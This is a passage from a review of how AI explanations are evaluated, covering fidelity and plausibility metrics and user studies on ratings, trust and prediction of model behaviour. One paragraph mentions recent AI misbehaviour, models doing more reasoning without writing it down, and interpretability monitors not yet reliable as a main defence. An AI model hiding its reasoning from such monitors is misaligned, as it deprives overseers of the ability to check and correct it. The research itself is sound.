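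An explanation can pass this test on average and still leave out a mechanism that matters for rare inputs. Suppose the lender's model is a network with one pathway for income and debt and another for guarantors, and an explanation names only the first. At one branch, one applicant in 1,000 has a guarantor. For each applicant, the evaluator replaces the value in the guarantor pathway with the value for a randomly chosen applicant. Nearly all the replacements leave the value at "no guarantor", so on average at least 998 of the 1,000 decisions stay the same. But the altered model rejects almost every applicant who needed a guarantor to qualify.

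Zhao considers this kind of omission especially serious for safety, because a missing pathway may become active only on adversarial or unusual prompts. Testing more random inputs is an inefficient way to find such pathways. If a pathway affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Zhao recommends adding groups of prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms, though evaluators must guess what might trigger a mechanism they have not found.

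### Metrics that contain human expectations

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups. They classify each group by the type of explanation it suits, how much it depends on context, and the quality it measures. The seven qualities are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Under this scheme, LIME's local error measures fidelity and its number of features measures parsimony. A high score for one quality may not be evidence of another. Continuity, for example, requires similar inputs to receive similar explanations, so a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would score perfectly on continuity regardless of what the model did.

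The metrics on the list need no human subjects during the test, but one of them, plausibility, relies on human opinions collected earlier. Annotators highlight the passages they think justify an answer, and a program later calculates how closely an explanation's highlights match theirs. Gilpin and colleagues mention similar comparisons between a network's attention and human attention, and between generated explanations and a test set of examples.

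Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one decision showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Annotators looking for evidence of atheism would be unlikely to highlight these words. LIME's explanation would therefore score close to zero when compared with their highlights, while a false explanation that pointed to theological words would score well.

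The annotators know about religion but not about this classifier, so agreement with them measures faithfulness only if the classifier uses the same evidence they do. Judging heatmaps by eye is no more reliable. The model and the explanation method can each be sound or flawed, and Dembinsky and colleagues show that judging by plausibility leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations.

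### Whether faithfulness and plausibility improve together

Sun's doctoral thesis has more mixed results than *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, which reports a positive correlation. In a comparison of highlighted single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, phrase pairs did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. A developer who chose highlights only for their agreement with the annotations could therefore end up with less faithful ones.

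Two other experiments show that both qualities can improve. Sun and colleagues used highlights to guide a model's written explanations. In one experiment, they trained the model with the highlights as additional input. In the other, they steered the model while it wrote, so that it explained its uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. Both methods produced more faithful explanations, and human evaluators generally found them less redundant, more helpful and better overall.

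How much this proves depends on the test of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues tested the trained model by inserting words into its input. If an inserted word changed the model's answer, a faithful explanation had to mention that word. They acknowledge the objection that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal process produced the answer and the explanation.

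Sun and colleagues trained language models to do better on one metric for the faithfulness of their chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, then scored them on other faithfulness metrics. Gains on one metric did not consistently carry over to the others. Training on some metrics made the written reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while training on others changed the text less noticeably. Sun concludes that plausibility and these measures of faithfulness "need not improve together". Developers who want reasoning that is both plausible and faithful therefore have to measure both qualities, and a claim that the two improved together holds only for the faithfulness metric used.

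### How far complete accounts have come

Researchers have long hoped to explain whole networks as well as single behaviors. Anthropic's interpretability team historically made this its main goal, planning to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that a complete account had proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had moved toward safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. Turning internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

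Besides difficulty, Lindsey attributes the change to recent misbehavior by AI systems that needed investigating and to models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value.

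Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Putting the rewritten activations back into a language model in place of the originals gives some idea of how much the method leaves out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made this damage look small by reporting the change in loss, the model's average surprise at the next piece of text, on a linear scale. That scale hides the fact that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

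Some researchers are now more optimistic. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one image model with an improved architecture, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes related work by Cammarata's company, Goodfire. In that work, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in certain layers raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, and automatically written explanations helped predict when neurons would fire. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these results hold for those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

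These results make a complete account more plausible, but someone could understand most neurons individually without knowing how they produce a behavior together. Bushnaq's warning also applies to the 2.9 percent, because a model can lose a lot of ability while its average loss rises only slightly. Rare inputs contribute little to an average, so some of the removed activations could matter only for unusual prompts.

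A perfect fidelity score shows only that an explanation agrees with the model on the inputs tried. Suppose a developer rewrote the lender's full rule with "x₃ = 1" in place of "has a guarantor". The rule would still reproduce all 100 decisions, so its fidelity score would not change, but an applicant could no longer tell from it that finding a guarantor could get the loan approved.

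## What people say about explanations, and how their knowledge changes it

The simplest way to find out whether applicants find "has a guarantor" clearer than "x₃ = 1" is to ask them, since a developer can't learn this by checking the explanation against the model. Researchers have people rate explanations on a scale, rank them, or write down what they think of them. The answers show how people receive an explanation, including whether they find it clear and whether it makes them trust the system, but not whether it describes the model accurately, because the people answering usually know the model only through the explanation.

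In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 online participants seven charts explaining a model's predictions, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Participants saw each chart once alone and once with a text about it written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. When the text was present, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose by about a quarter of a point. People with the least previous exposure to such charts gained the most.

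The text clearly made people feel that they understood more, but nobody tested whether they did. It also went beyond describing the charts, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies. The text beside one heatmap reported that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. A participant could trust the prediction more after reading that without learning anything about how the model worked. Truss and colleagues calculate that the increase in reported understanding accounts for nearly all of the increase in trust. But the same person rated both trust and understanding for the same screen, so a generally good impression could have raised both ratings.

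### Three robots that made the same moves

In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each of which succeeded once and failed once. All three used the same program and took identical actions but "thought out loud" differently, so only the explanations could affect people's opinions.

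One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday English. Another only announced them, with statements such as "I will move right". The third recited its Q-values, the program's numerical estimates of how much future reward each available action would bring. The program always chose the action with the highest value. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which number belonged to which action.

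One group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course, who had already taken exams on the learning technique the robots used. The other was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Participants ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities, without ties, and explained each ranking in writing. In the table, "level" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

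| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability of the explanations | reasons, then actions, then numbers | reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Confidence in the robot's ability | reasons first, actions and numbers level | reasons and actions level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | reasons, then numbers, then actions | all level |
| Friendliness | reasons, then actions, then numbers | reasons, then actions, then numbers |
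| Willingness to give it a second chance | reasons first, actions and numbers level | reasons and actions level, numbers last |

The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its sentences came from a translation program trained on human explanations, so they expressed what a person might plausibly have been thinking while making the same moves. Unlike the numbers, they did not describe the robot's own calculation. People therefore ranked a plausible explanation above a faithful one, although the faithful one had no labels and was almost unreadable.

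### Why both groups believed in the numbers

People without an AI background ranked the numerical robot last on four of the five qualities, but ranked it equal to the others on intelligence. Many wrote that they were impressed because they could not follow it. "Because I could not understand" the output, one wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

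The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, yet they ranked it as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, although all three robots were following the same one. Many also believed they could use the numbers to find and fix faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. One student, who hoped to use the course material to diagnose the robot, wrote, "Numbers are concrete and objective, language is not." A few students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Even fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward.

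Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted because Q-values show which action the program rates highest but not how it arrived at that rating. An engineer trying to find out why a robot walked into the lava would learn little from them. The researchers attribute the students' faith to a mental shortcut, probably formed through experience with numbers and algorithms, that links mathematics with logic and with things a person can repair. People without that experience had no reason to expect the numbers to help with repairs, so only the mystery of the numbers impressed them.

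Training in AI changed the reason for this bias, but the students were still more prone to it than the other group. Across all five qualities, their odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were 2.15 times those of the other group. The difference was statistically significant for understandability, confidence and second chances, but not for intelligence, where both groups overrated the robot. Some of the difference in understandability may be justified, since a few students did decode the numbers. But that can hardly explain why the students as a whole had as much confidence in this robot as in the one whose announcements they understood better.

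This bias differs from the one in Herman's argument, where users prefer explanations whose content matches their beliefs about the model. The participants had few beliefs about the robots' program, and their preconceptions were about the format of an explanation. A developer could therefore remove every flattering falsehood from an explanation and still gain unearned trust by adding decimals.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) used these findings to define a kind of harm that can occur without intent to deceive. The researchers had shown the true Q-values in good faith and did not expect unlabeled numbers to raise anyone's opinion of a robot. Someone acting in bad faith could exploit the same reaction with manipulated numbers. Ehsan and Riedl suggest interrupting the reaction, for example by asking readers what the robot would do if the values were different.

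Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have an AI background, so the students may have differed from the online workers in other ways, such as how much technology they used. Undergraduates may also react differently from experienced engineers. Participants could not rank the robots as tied, so those who correctly thought them equally intelligent had no way to say so. But arbitrary rankings would have largely canceled out, so the consistent preferences still need an explanation.

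### Clear explanations and unwarranted conclusions

The robot experiment recorded people's opinions but didn't test their understanding. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) did both with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read explanations of a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Both models are simple enough to explain with perfect faithfulness, so any mistake came from how participants read the explanation, not from inaccuracies in it.

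Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Participants could tell from the explanation whether one of the statements was true or false. The other was about something related that the explanation left out, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left out | Correct answers about what it showed |
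|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary | how important those two measurements are | 85% |
| Feature importance | how much the model relies on each measurement overall | whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | a small change that would alter one person's result | how important the changed measurements are | 53% |
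| The model itself | the tree, or the equation and its weights | the combined impact of several measurements | 50% |

People were much worse at noticing what was missing. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39 percent correctly answered "cannot infer", only slightly more than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They did significantly worse with the other three kinds of explanation. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

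People understood the decision surface and feature importance chart best and rated them easiest to understand, but both led people to draw conclusions that the explanations did not support. Participants were also more confident when they drew such a conclusion than when they correctly declined to, and the difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself. A high clarity rating may therefore be accurate about what an explanation shows without indicating what else readers will infer from it. In the lender example, an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and no guarantor might read "The model would have approved you if your debt had been under 10". This is true, but the applicant may conclude that debt affects the model's decision most and never look for a guarantor.

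Xuan and colleagues conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more likely to mislead. Their results only partly support this. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the two charts and misled fewer people, which fits the conclusion. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and their regression showed no significant difference between it and either chart in how often people noticed the gaps. Participants who best understood what the explanations showed were also not significantly better or worse at noticing what was missing. The statements varied between explanations too, so some gaps may have been harder to spot. With every kind of explanation, people understood what it showed better than they recognized what it left out.

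Prior knowledge may account for some of the errors. Participants shown feature importance judged whether increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the model's predicted risk of diabetes. The chart didn't show whether either measurement raised or lowered the risk, but many people have heard that excess weight is linked to diabetes. Someone who answered "true" may have misread the chart or relied on that knowledge, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Xuan and colleagues also suggest that confirmation bias caused some misreadings.

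More educated participants did slightly better on both kinds of statement, and education was the only one of the six traits analyzed that was significantly related to noticing gaps. Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored slightly higher on what the explanations showed (2.74 out of 4, against 2.46 for the others), but this background was not significantly related to noticing what the explanations left out.

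### Pairing explanations to cover each other's gaps

A list of everything an explanation leaves out would be too long to read. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation that supplies the information readers are most likely to invent. In its example, an attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more frequent exercise would together change the prediction. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol does.

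The second explanation should add something new, offer a broader or more detailed view, avoid repetition and share enough context with the first for readers to connect them. Xuan and colleagues express the balance as

information gain = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first.

If the second explanation contains 10 units of information and shares 3 with the first, the gain is 7. With no overlap the gain would be 10, but readers might not see how the two explanations fit together. So far the formula is more of a guide than a measurement, because it counts only intelligible information and the proposal doesn't settle on a way to estimate that. The options it lists include the number of features and the length of the text.

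It is not obvious which explanations to pair. The 2024 paper suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals, but the 2025 proposal gives a counterfactual with *global* feature importance as an example of a poor match, because the counterfactual concerns a single person and global feature importance concerns the whole model. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested whether pairs reduce misreading. They acknowledge that a complex pair could overload readers, and that how well two explanations complement each other may depend on the reader.

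### Which personal traits matter

If background changes how people read explanations, developers might tailor explanations to each user. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for traits that would justify this and found very few. They gave 149 online participants 20 minutes to check as many as they could of 100 comments that an AI system had labeled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME, which approximates a model's behavior around a single decision, supplied the ten most important words and their weights. Participants could correct both the labels and the weights.

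Afterwards they rated their trust in the system and how well they thought they understood it. They also answered 12 questions that tested their understanding, worth up to 15 points in total. The researchers compared these results with each person's age, gender, previous experience with AI and scores on five personality traits.

Only age and openness, the trait of being curious and receptive to new ideas, predicted tested understanding, with older and more open participants scoring lower. The result for openness is doubtful because the short questionnaire measures that trait less reliably than the others. A participant 20 years older than another scored about one point lower on average, and age and personality together explained only about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Previous experience with AI predicted neither understanding nor trust, and no combination of traits reliably predicted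 trust.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and question whether personalizing explanations is worth the effort. Their study is good evidence against tailoring explanations to a lay user's gender or modest experience with AI. It is weaker evidence that expertise has no effect, because few participants had any. Nearly all rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ehsan and colleagues compared people with no AI knowledge to students who had passed a test on it, which is a far larger difference. They also measured opinions of the robots instead of test scores, so the two results are compatible. Nimmo and colleagues recommend studying larger groups such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators.

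Lay users who react similarly to an explanation may still share a bias. Herman warned that comparing groups cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares. For example, nearly everyone has a view on which words are offensive, and may find an explanation convincing because it highlights those words.

In the same data, participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores, with a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust was also unrelated to test scores, but participants who felt they understood the system better tended to trust it more. The test covered the interface as well as the model's predictions, so it did not measure understanding of the model alone. However, experiments in which people predicted a model's outputs have also found that ratings do not indicate which explanations help.

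### Whose ratings to collect

Even when a rating measures only plausibility, it depends on who gives it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) makes this argument about self-explanations, the reasons that language models write for their own answers. A lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor notices its flawed reasoning or invented facts. The paper concludes that researchers should collect and assess plausibility ratings according to the raters' expertise.

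Averaging everyone's ratings can hide the difference between lay readers and experts. Suppose lay readers rate an explanation 4 out of 5 and doctors rate it 2. A sample of 80 lay readers and 20 doctors would average 3.6, while one of 20 lay readers and 80 doctors would average 2.4, even though each group's ratings are the same in both samples. Reporting the groups separately avoids this problem and lets a hospital see which rating applies to its staff.

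Researchers would also have to decide which expertise to record. The doctor in the example knows the subject, while the students in the robot experiment knew about AI, and a person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A programmer might recognize that a table of numbers explains nothing, yet accept a false claim about drug doses. The robot experiment suggests that the more expert group should not automatically set the standard, because the students' training made them more trusting of numbers they could not interpret.

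Experts can also disagree for good reasons. Two people checking for hate speech may label the same message differently, or give it the same label for different reasons, depending on their backgrounds and values. Researchers often score plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with a single human one, so they count other valid explanations as mistakes. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend allowing for several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective.

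These changes would show more accurately how different people receive an explanation, but the ratings would still measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Even a doctor judges the medicine in an explanation without access to the model's workings. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. A doctor who rates such an explanation low for its bad medicine may be marking down an accurate account of the model's mistake.

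## Testing whether people can predict the model

An experimenter can ask a doctor to predict what the model will recommend for another patient, rather than to rate an explanation. The right answer is whatever the model recommends, even if it is bad medicine. The doctor's opinion of the explanation therefore doesn't determine the score.

Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate a system's behavior in more situations. Among tests with human readers, prediction tests come closest to this definition. The experimenter chooses the situations and counts how many the reader anticipates, though the count also reflects the reader's skill.

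### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, with the explanation shown beside the input, is too easy with many methods. LIME's explanation of a loan decision, for example, can include an estimated probability of approval, which the reader only has to copy. Experimenters can avoid this by explaining some cases and testing readers on others. For the lender's model, such a test would have four steps:

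1. The reader studies several applicants and the model's decision on each.
2. The reader predicts the model's decisions for a new set of applicants.
3. The reader studies the original applicants again, now with an explanation of each decision.
4. The reader predicts the decisions for the new set a second time.

In counterfactual simulation, the reader works on one case at a time and has no examples to remember. They see the model's decision on one applicant and predict what it would decide if a detail such as the debt were different. Afterwards they read an explanation of the original decision and predict again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

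without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's output for it, x′ is the altered input, e is the explanation and P is the reader. The two lines differ only in the explanation.

Forward simulation tests whether readers can apply what they learned from explained cases to unrelated ones. Counterfactual simulation tests whether they can use the explanation of one decision to work out what would have changed it, which an applicant needs to know before paying off a debt and applying again.

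### Uplift and the reader's starting point

Readers can often predict much of a model's behavior before they see any explanation, so experimenters report uplift, the improvement over that baseline.

Suppose a loan officer already believes that lenders want high income and low debt, and happens to use the same limits as the lender's model. The officer correctly predicts 90 of the model's 100 decisions without an explanation. A novice who answers "reject" every time gets 50 right, because the model rejects 50 of the applicants. Both then read that the model approves people with an income of at least 40 and debt under 10, and each predicts 90 decisions correctly. Without a baseline score for each person, the explanation would seem equally useful to both, although it raised the novice's score by 40 points and left the officer's unchanged.

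The baseline can also change which explanation looks better. In the table, the officer adds each explanation to their existing beliefs, while the novice approves only the people the explanation mentions.

| Explanation | Officer's correct predictions | Novice's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 |
| "The model approves people with an income of at least 40 and debt under 10" | 90 (uplift 0) | 90 (uplift 40) |
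| "The model approves everyone who has a guarantor" | 100 (uplift 10) | 60 (uplift 10) |

The income and debt rule is better for the novice, and the guarantor rule is better for the officer. In a group with equal numbers of each, the income and debt rule has the higher average uplift, at 20 points against 10. If nine in ten readers are officers, its average falls to 4 points and the guarantor rule's is higher. An average uplift therefore applies only to readers who start with similar knowledge.

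An explanation can be useful even when it produces zero uplift. The officer had only assumed that the model used income and debt, and the explanation confirmed it, but a count of correct predictions doesn't distinguish a lucky assumption from knowledge.

### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation with controls that earlier studies lacked. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and trained them in the test procedure. They excluded three people for low screening scores or rushing and tested ten others a second time, which gave them 2,166 predictions from 39 tests.

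One set of models judged whether an excerpt from a movie review was positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test paired one of these tasks with one of five explanation methods.

In the forward test, Hase and Bansal explained different inputs from the ones they tested, so people could not score well by copying answers without understanding the model. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing. To get a baseline, Hase and Bansal also measured each person's accuracy on the same questions before showing any explanations.

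The third control balanced the inputs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. The main models were correct about 81 percent of the time on reviews and 83 percent on incomes. On an ordinary sample, a person could have predicted the model's output at those rates by always giving the true answer, but on balanced inputs that strategy scores 50 percent. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the model's output half the time, so repeating the original output also scored 50 percent. These measures keep such shortcuts from beating chance, but people can still interpret an explanation to fit their beliefs.

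Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, a method that explained only a few easy cases might have scored highest.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data.

| Method | What people saw | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
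|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | five features and their weights | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | conditions under which the output rarely changes | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | the most similar known example, with important features | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | edits that lead to the opposite output | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
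| Composite | a combination of the other four | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. Accuracy before the explanations averaged 63 percent on text and 71 percent on tabular data, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Combining four explanations did not clearly help, although the combination included, in some form, everything that had helped elsewhere.

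The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a gain of about 2 points to 20 for LIME on tabular data, from a gain of 1 to 18 for Prototype in counterfactual tests, and from a loss of 15 to a gain of 11 for Decision Boundary on text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the other methods are useless. It also doesn't firmly establish that LIME and Prototype help in those two cases, because the table contains 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the usual 5 percent level.

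Prototype is also a model itself, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples. People in the Prototype group predicted that model's outputs, while those shown LIME predicted the outputs of an ordinary neural network. Prototype's gain may therefore come from the kind of model as well as from the explanation.

Practice could also have caused the gains. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, and no group repeated the questions without explanations. But several explanation methods produced changes close to zero, so practice alone probably did little.

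### Why ratings and predictions came apart

Hase and Bansal also had people rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, but Composite produced no significant improvement in any test. Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data (4.20) but was the only method with a significant gain in counterfactual tests.

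The researchers then checked whether people were more often right about the cases whose explanations they rated highly, and found no evidence that they were. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. These ranges include zero, but ratings would be useful if the true change were near the upper ends. The finding is therefore a reason not to rely on ratings, but it doesn't prove that they carry no information. Similarly, Nimmo and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores.

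A reasonable explanation can fail to help people predict the model. In one question, the model classed this excerpt as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classed it as negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the change, and no method improved on the baseline.

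Anchor's explanation had given "bittersweet" as a condition that was enough for a positive output, so readers couldn't use it to predict the output for a sentence without the word. LIME's explanation included all three replaced words but gave them tiny weights, which suggested that changing them wouldn't affect the output. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. Similarly, an applicant who learns that a guarantor was enough for approval still doesn't know whether they would have qualified without one.

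Explanations helped more when they covered the words that stayed the same. In another review, LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the alteration did not change, and the only important negative word was replaced with a similar one, so readers could infer that the output would stay positive. After they read LIME's or Prototype's explanation, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6.

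### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Developers need to know which ways of shortening an explanation help. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and varied their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same terms appeared. Participants used the rules to recommend food or medicine to fictional aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each question concerned a different alien, and a dictionary listed which foods counted as grains or spices.

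The researchers recruited 900 online workers and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not take too long on any one answer. New concepts slowed these people most, by up to about 20 seconds per answer, while longer explanations slowed them by about 10 seconds. Repeated terms had no statistically significant effect on speed.

People also took longer when a concept was defined on a separate line than when its meaning was written out wherever the rules used it, which surprised the researchers. For example, a lender might define "low-risk" as having an income of at least 40 and debt under 10, then write "approve low-risk applicants". These results suggest that a newcomer would work faster if the approval rule stated both conditions directly. A loan officer who already thinks in terms of low-risk applicants might not, and Lage and colleagues leave the effect of familiar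 concepts to future work.

Participants were generally slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, probably because they had to work out the original answer before judging the effect of the change. Changes to the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded those who struggled with the practice questions, so any difficulty would mostly have shown up as slower answers.

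People's ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times, which seems to conflict with Hase and Bansal's finding. But these participants rated how hard an explanation was to use, which they could notice directly, while Hase and Bansal's participants judged whether an explanation revealed a model's reasons, which they could not see. Online workers may also prefer quick questions because answering them earns more per hour.

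The rules in this experiment did not come from a trained model, so it measured understandability but not whether the explanations were faithful to a model. An earlier version of the experiment, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), tested only whether people could verify that a recommendation fitted the rules. That paper cited Herman and deliberately left out explanations meant to persuade.

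### When the whole formula is harder to predict from

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a real model and far more people. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices using a model that added up a weighted value for each feature. Some saw a model with two features and others one with eight. Half of each group saw the complete formula, while the rest saw the model's estimates but no formula. The two models gave the same rounded estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' responses came from how the researchers presented the models.

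In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments. For each new apartment they guessed the model's estimate, then saw it and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured

simulation error = |model's estimate − participant's guess of that estimate|.

People who saw the two-feature formula had the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the eight-feature formula had the largest, even though it described the model completely and anyone with a calculator could have used it to reproduce every estimate. On average, they did worse than people who saw only examples of the model's estimates and no formula, so the complete description made the model harder for them to predict.

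Apartments in New York cost far more than most Americans are used to, and the unfamiliar prices could have distorted the result. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, and found the same pattern.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. People shown the two-feature formula followed its estimates no more closely than people shown the eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. When the researchers highlighted unusual apartments in a later experiment, this disadvantage almost disappeared, which suggests that the formula had distracted people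 from the odd layout.

The results of Kulesza and colleagues' music study were more favorable to long explanations. The study examined participants' mental models, the pictures people form of how a system works and use to predict what it will do. Participants whose explanations had high coverage named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, against 4.3 for the others, and 4.6 that it did not use, against 6.3. Greater soundness showed no comparable benefit, but people shown the least sound explanations gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One of them could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

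The study by Kulesza and colleagues is much weaker evidence than the apartment experiments, because it had only 17 participants and they described the recommender instead of predicting its choices. The two results may still be compatible. Kulesza and colleagues made their explanations more complete partly by describing another stage of the process, which people could not have guessed from the rest, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added six more terms to a sum that people already had trouble calculating.

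### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which avoids some of the difficulty of weights and formulas. In January 2026, Hong and Roth tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's behavior (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often.

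Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. In the follow-up, someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In a second phase, volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation. It mentioned the different shapes and weights, but also that the objects served different purposes and that the game would probably damage the Oscars. This explanation could reasonably support either prediction.

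The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. Predictions improved when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. Other explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction by including a plausible detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth call these explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

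The researchers also ran the test with two language models in place of the volunteers, and the gains looked much larger. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no.

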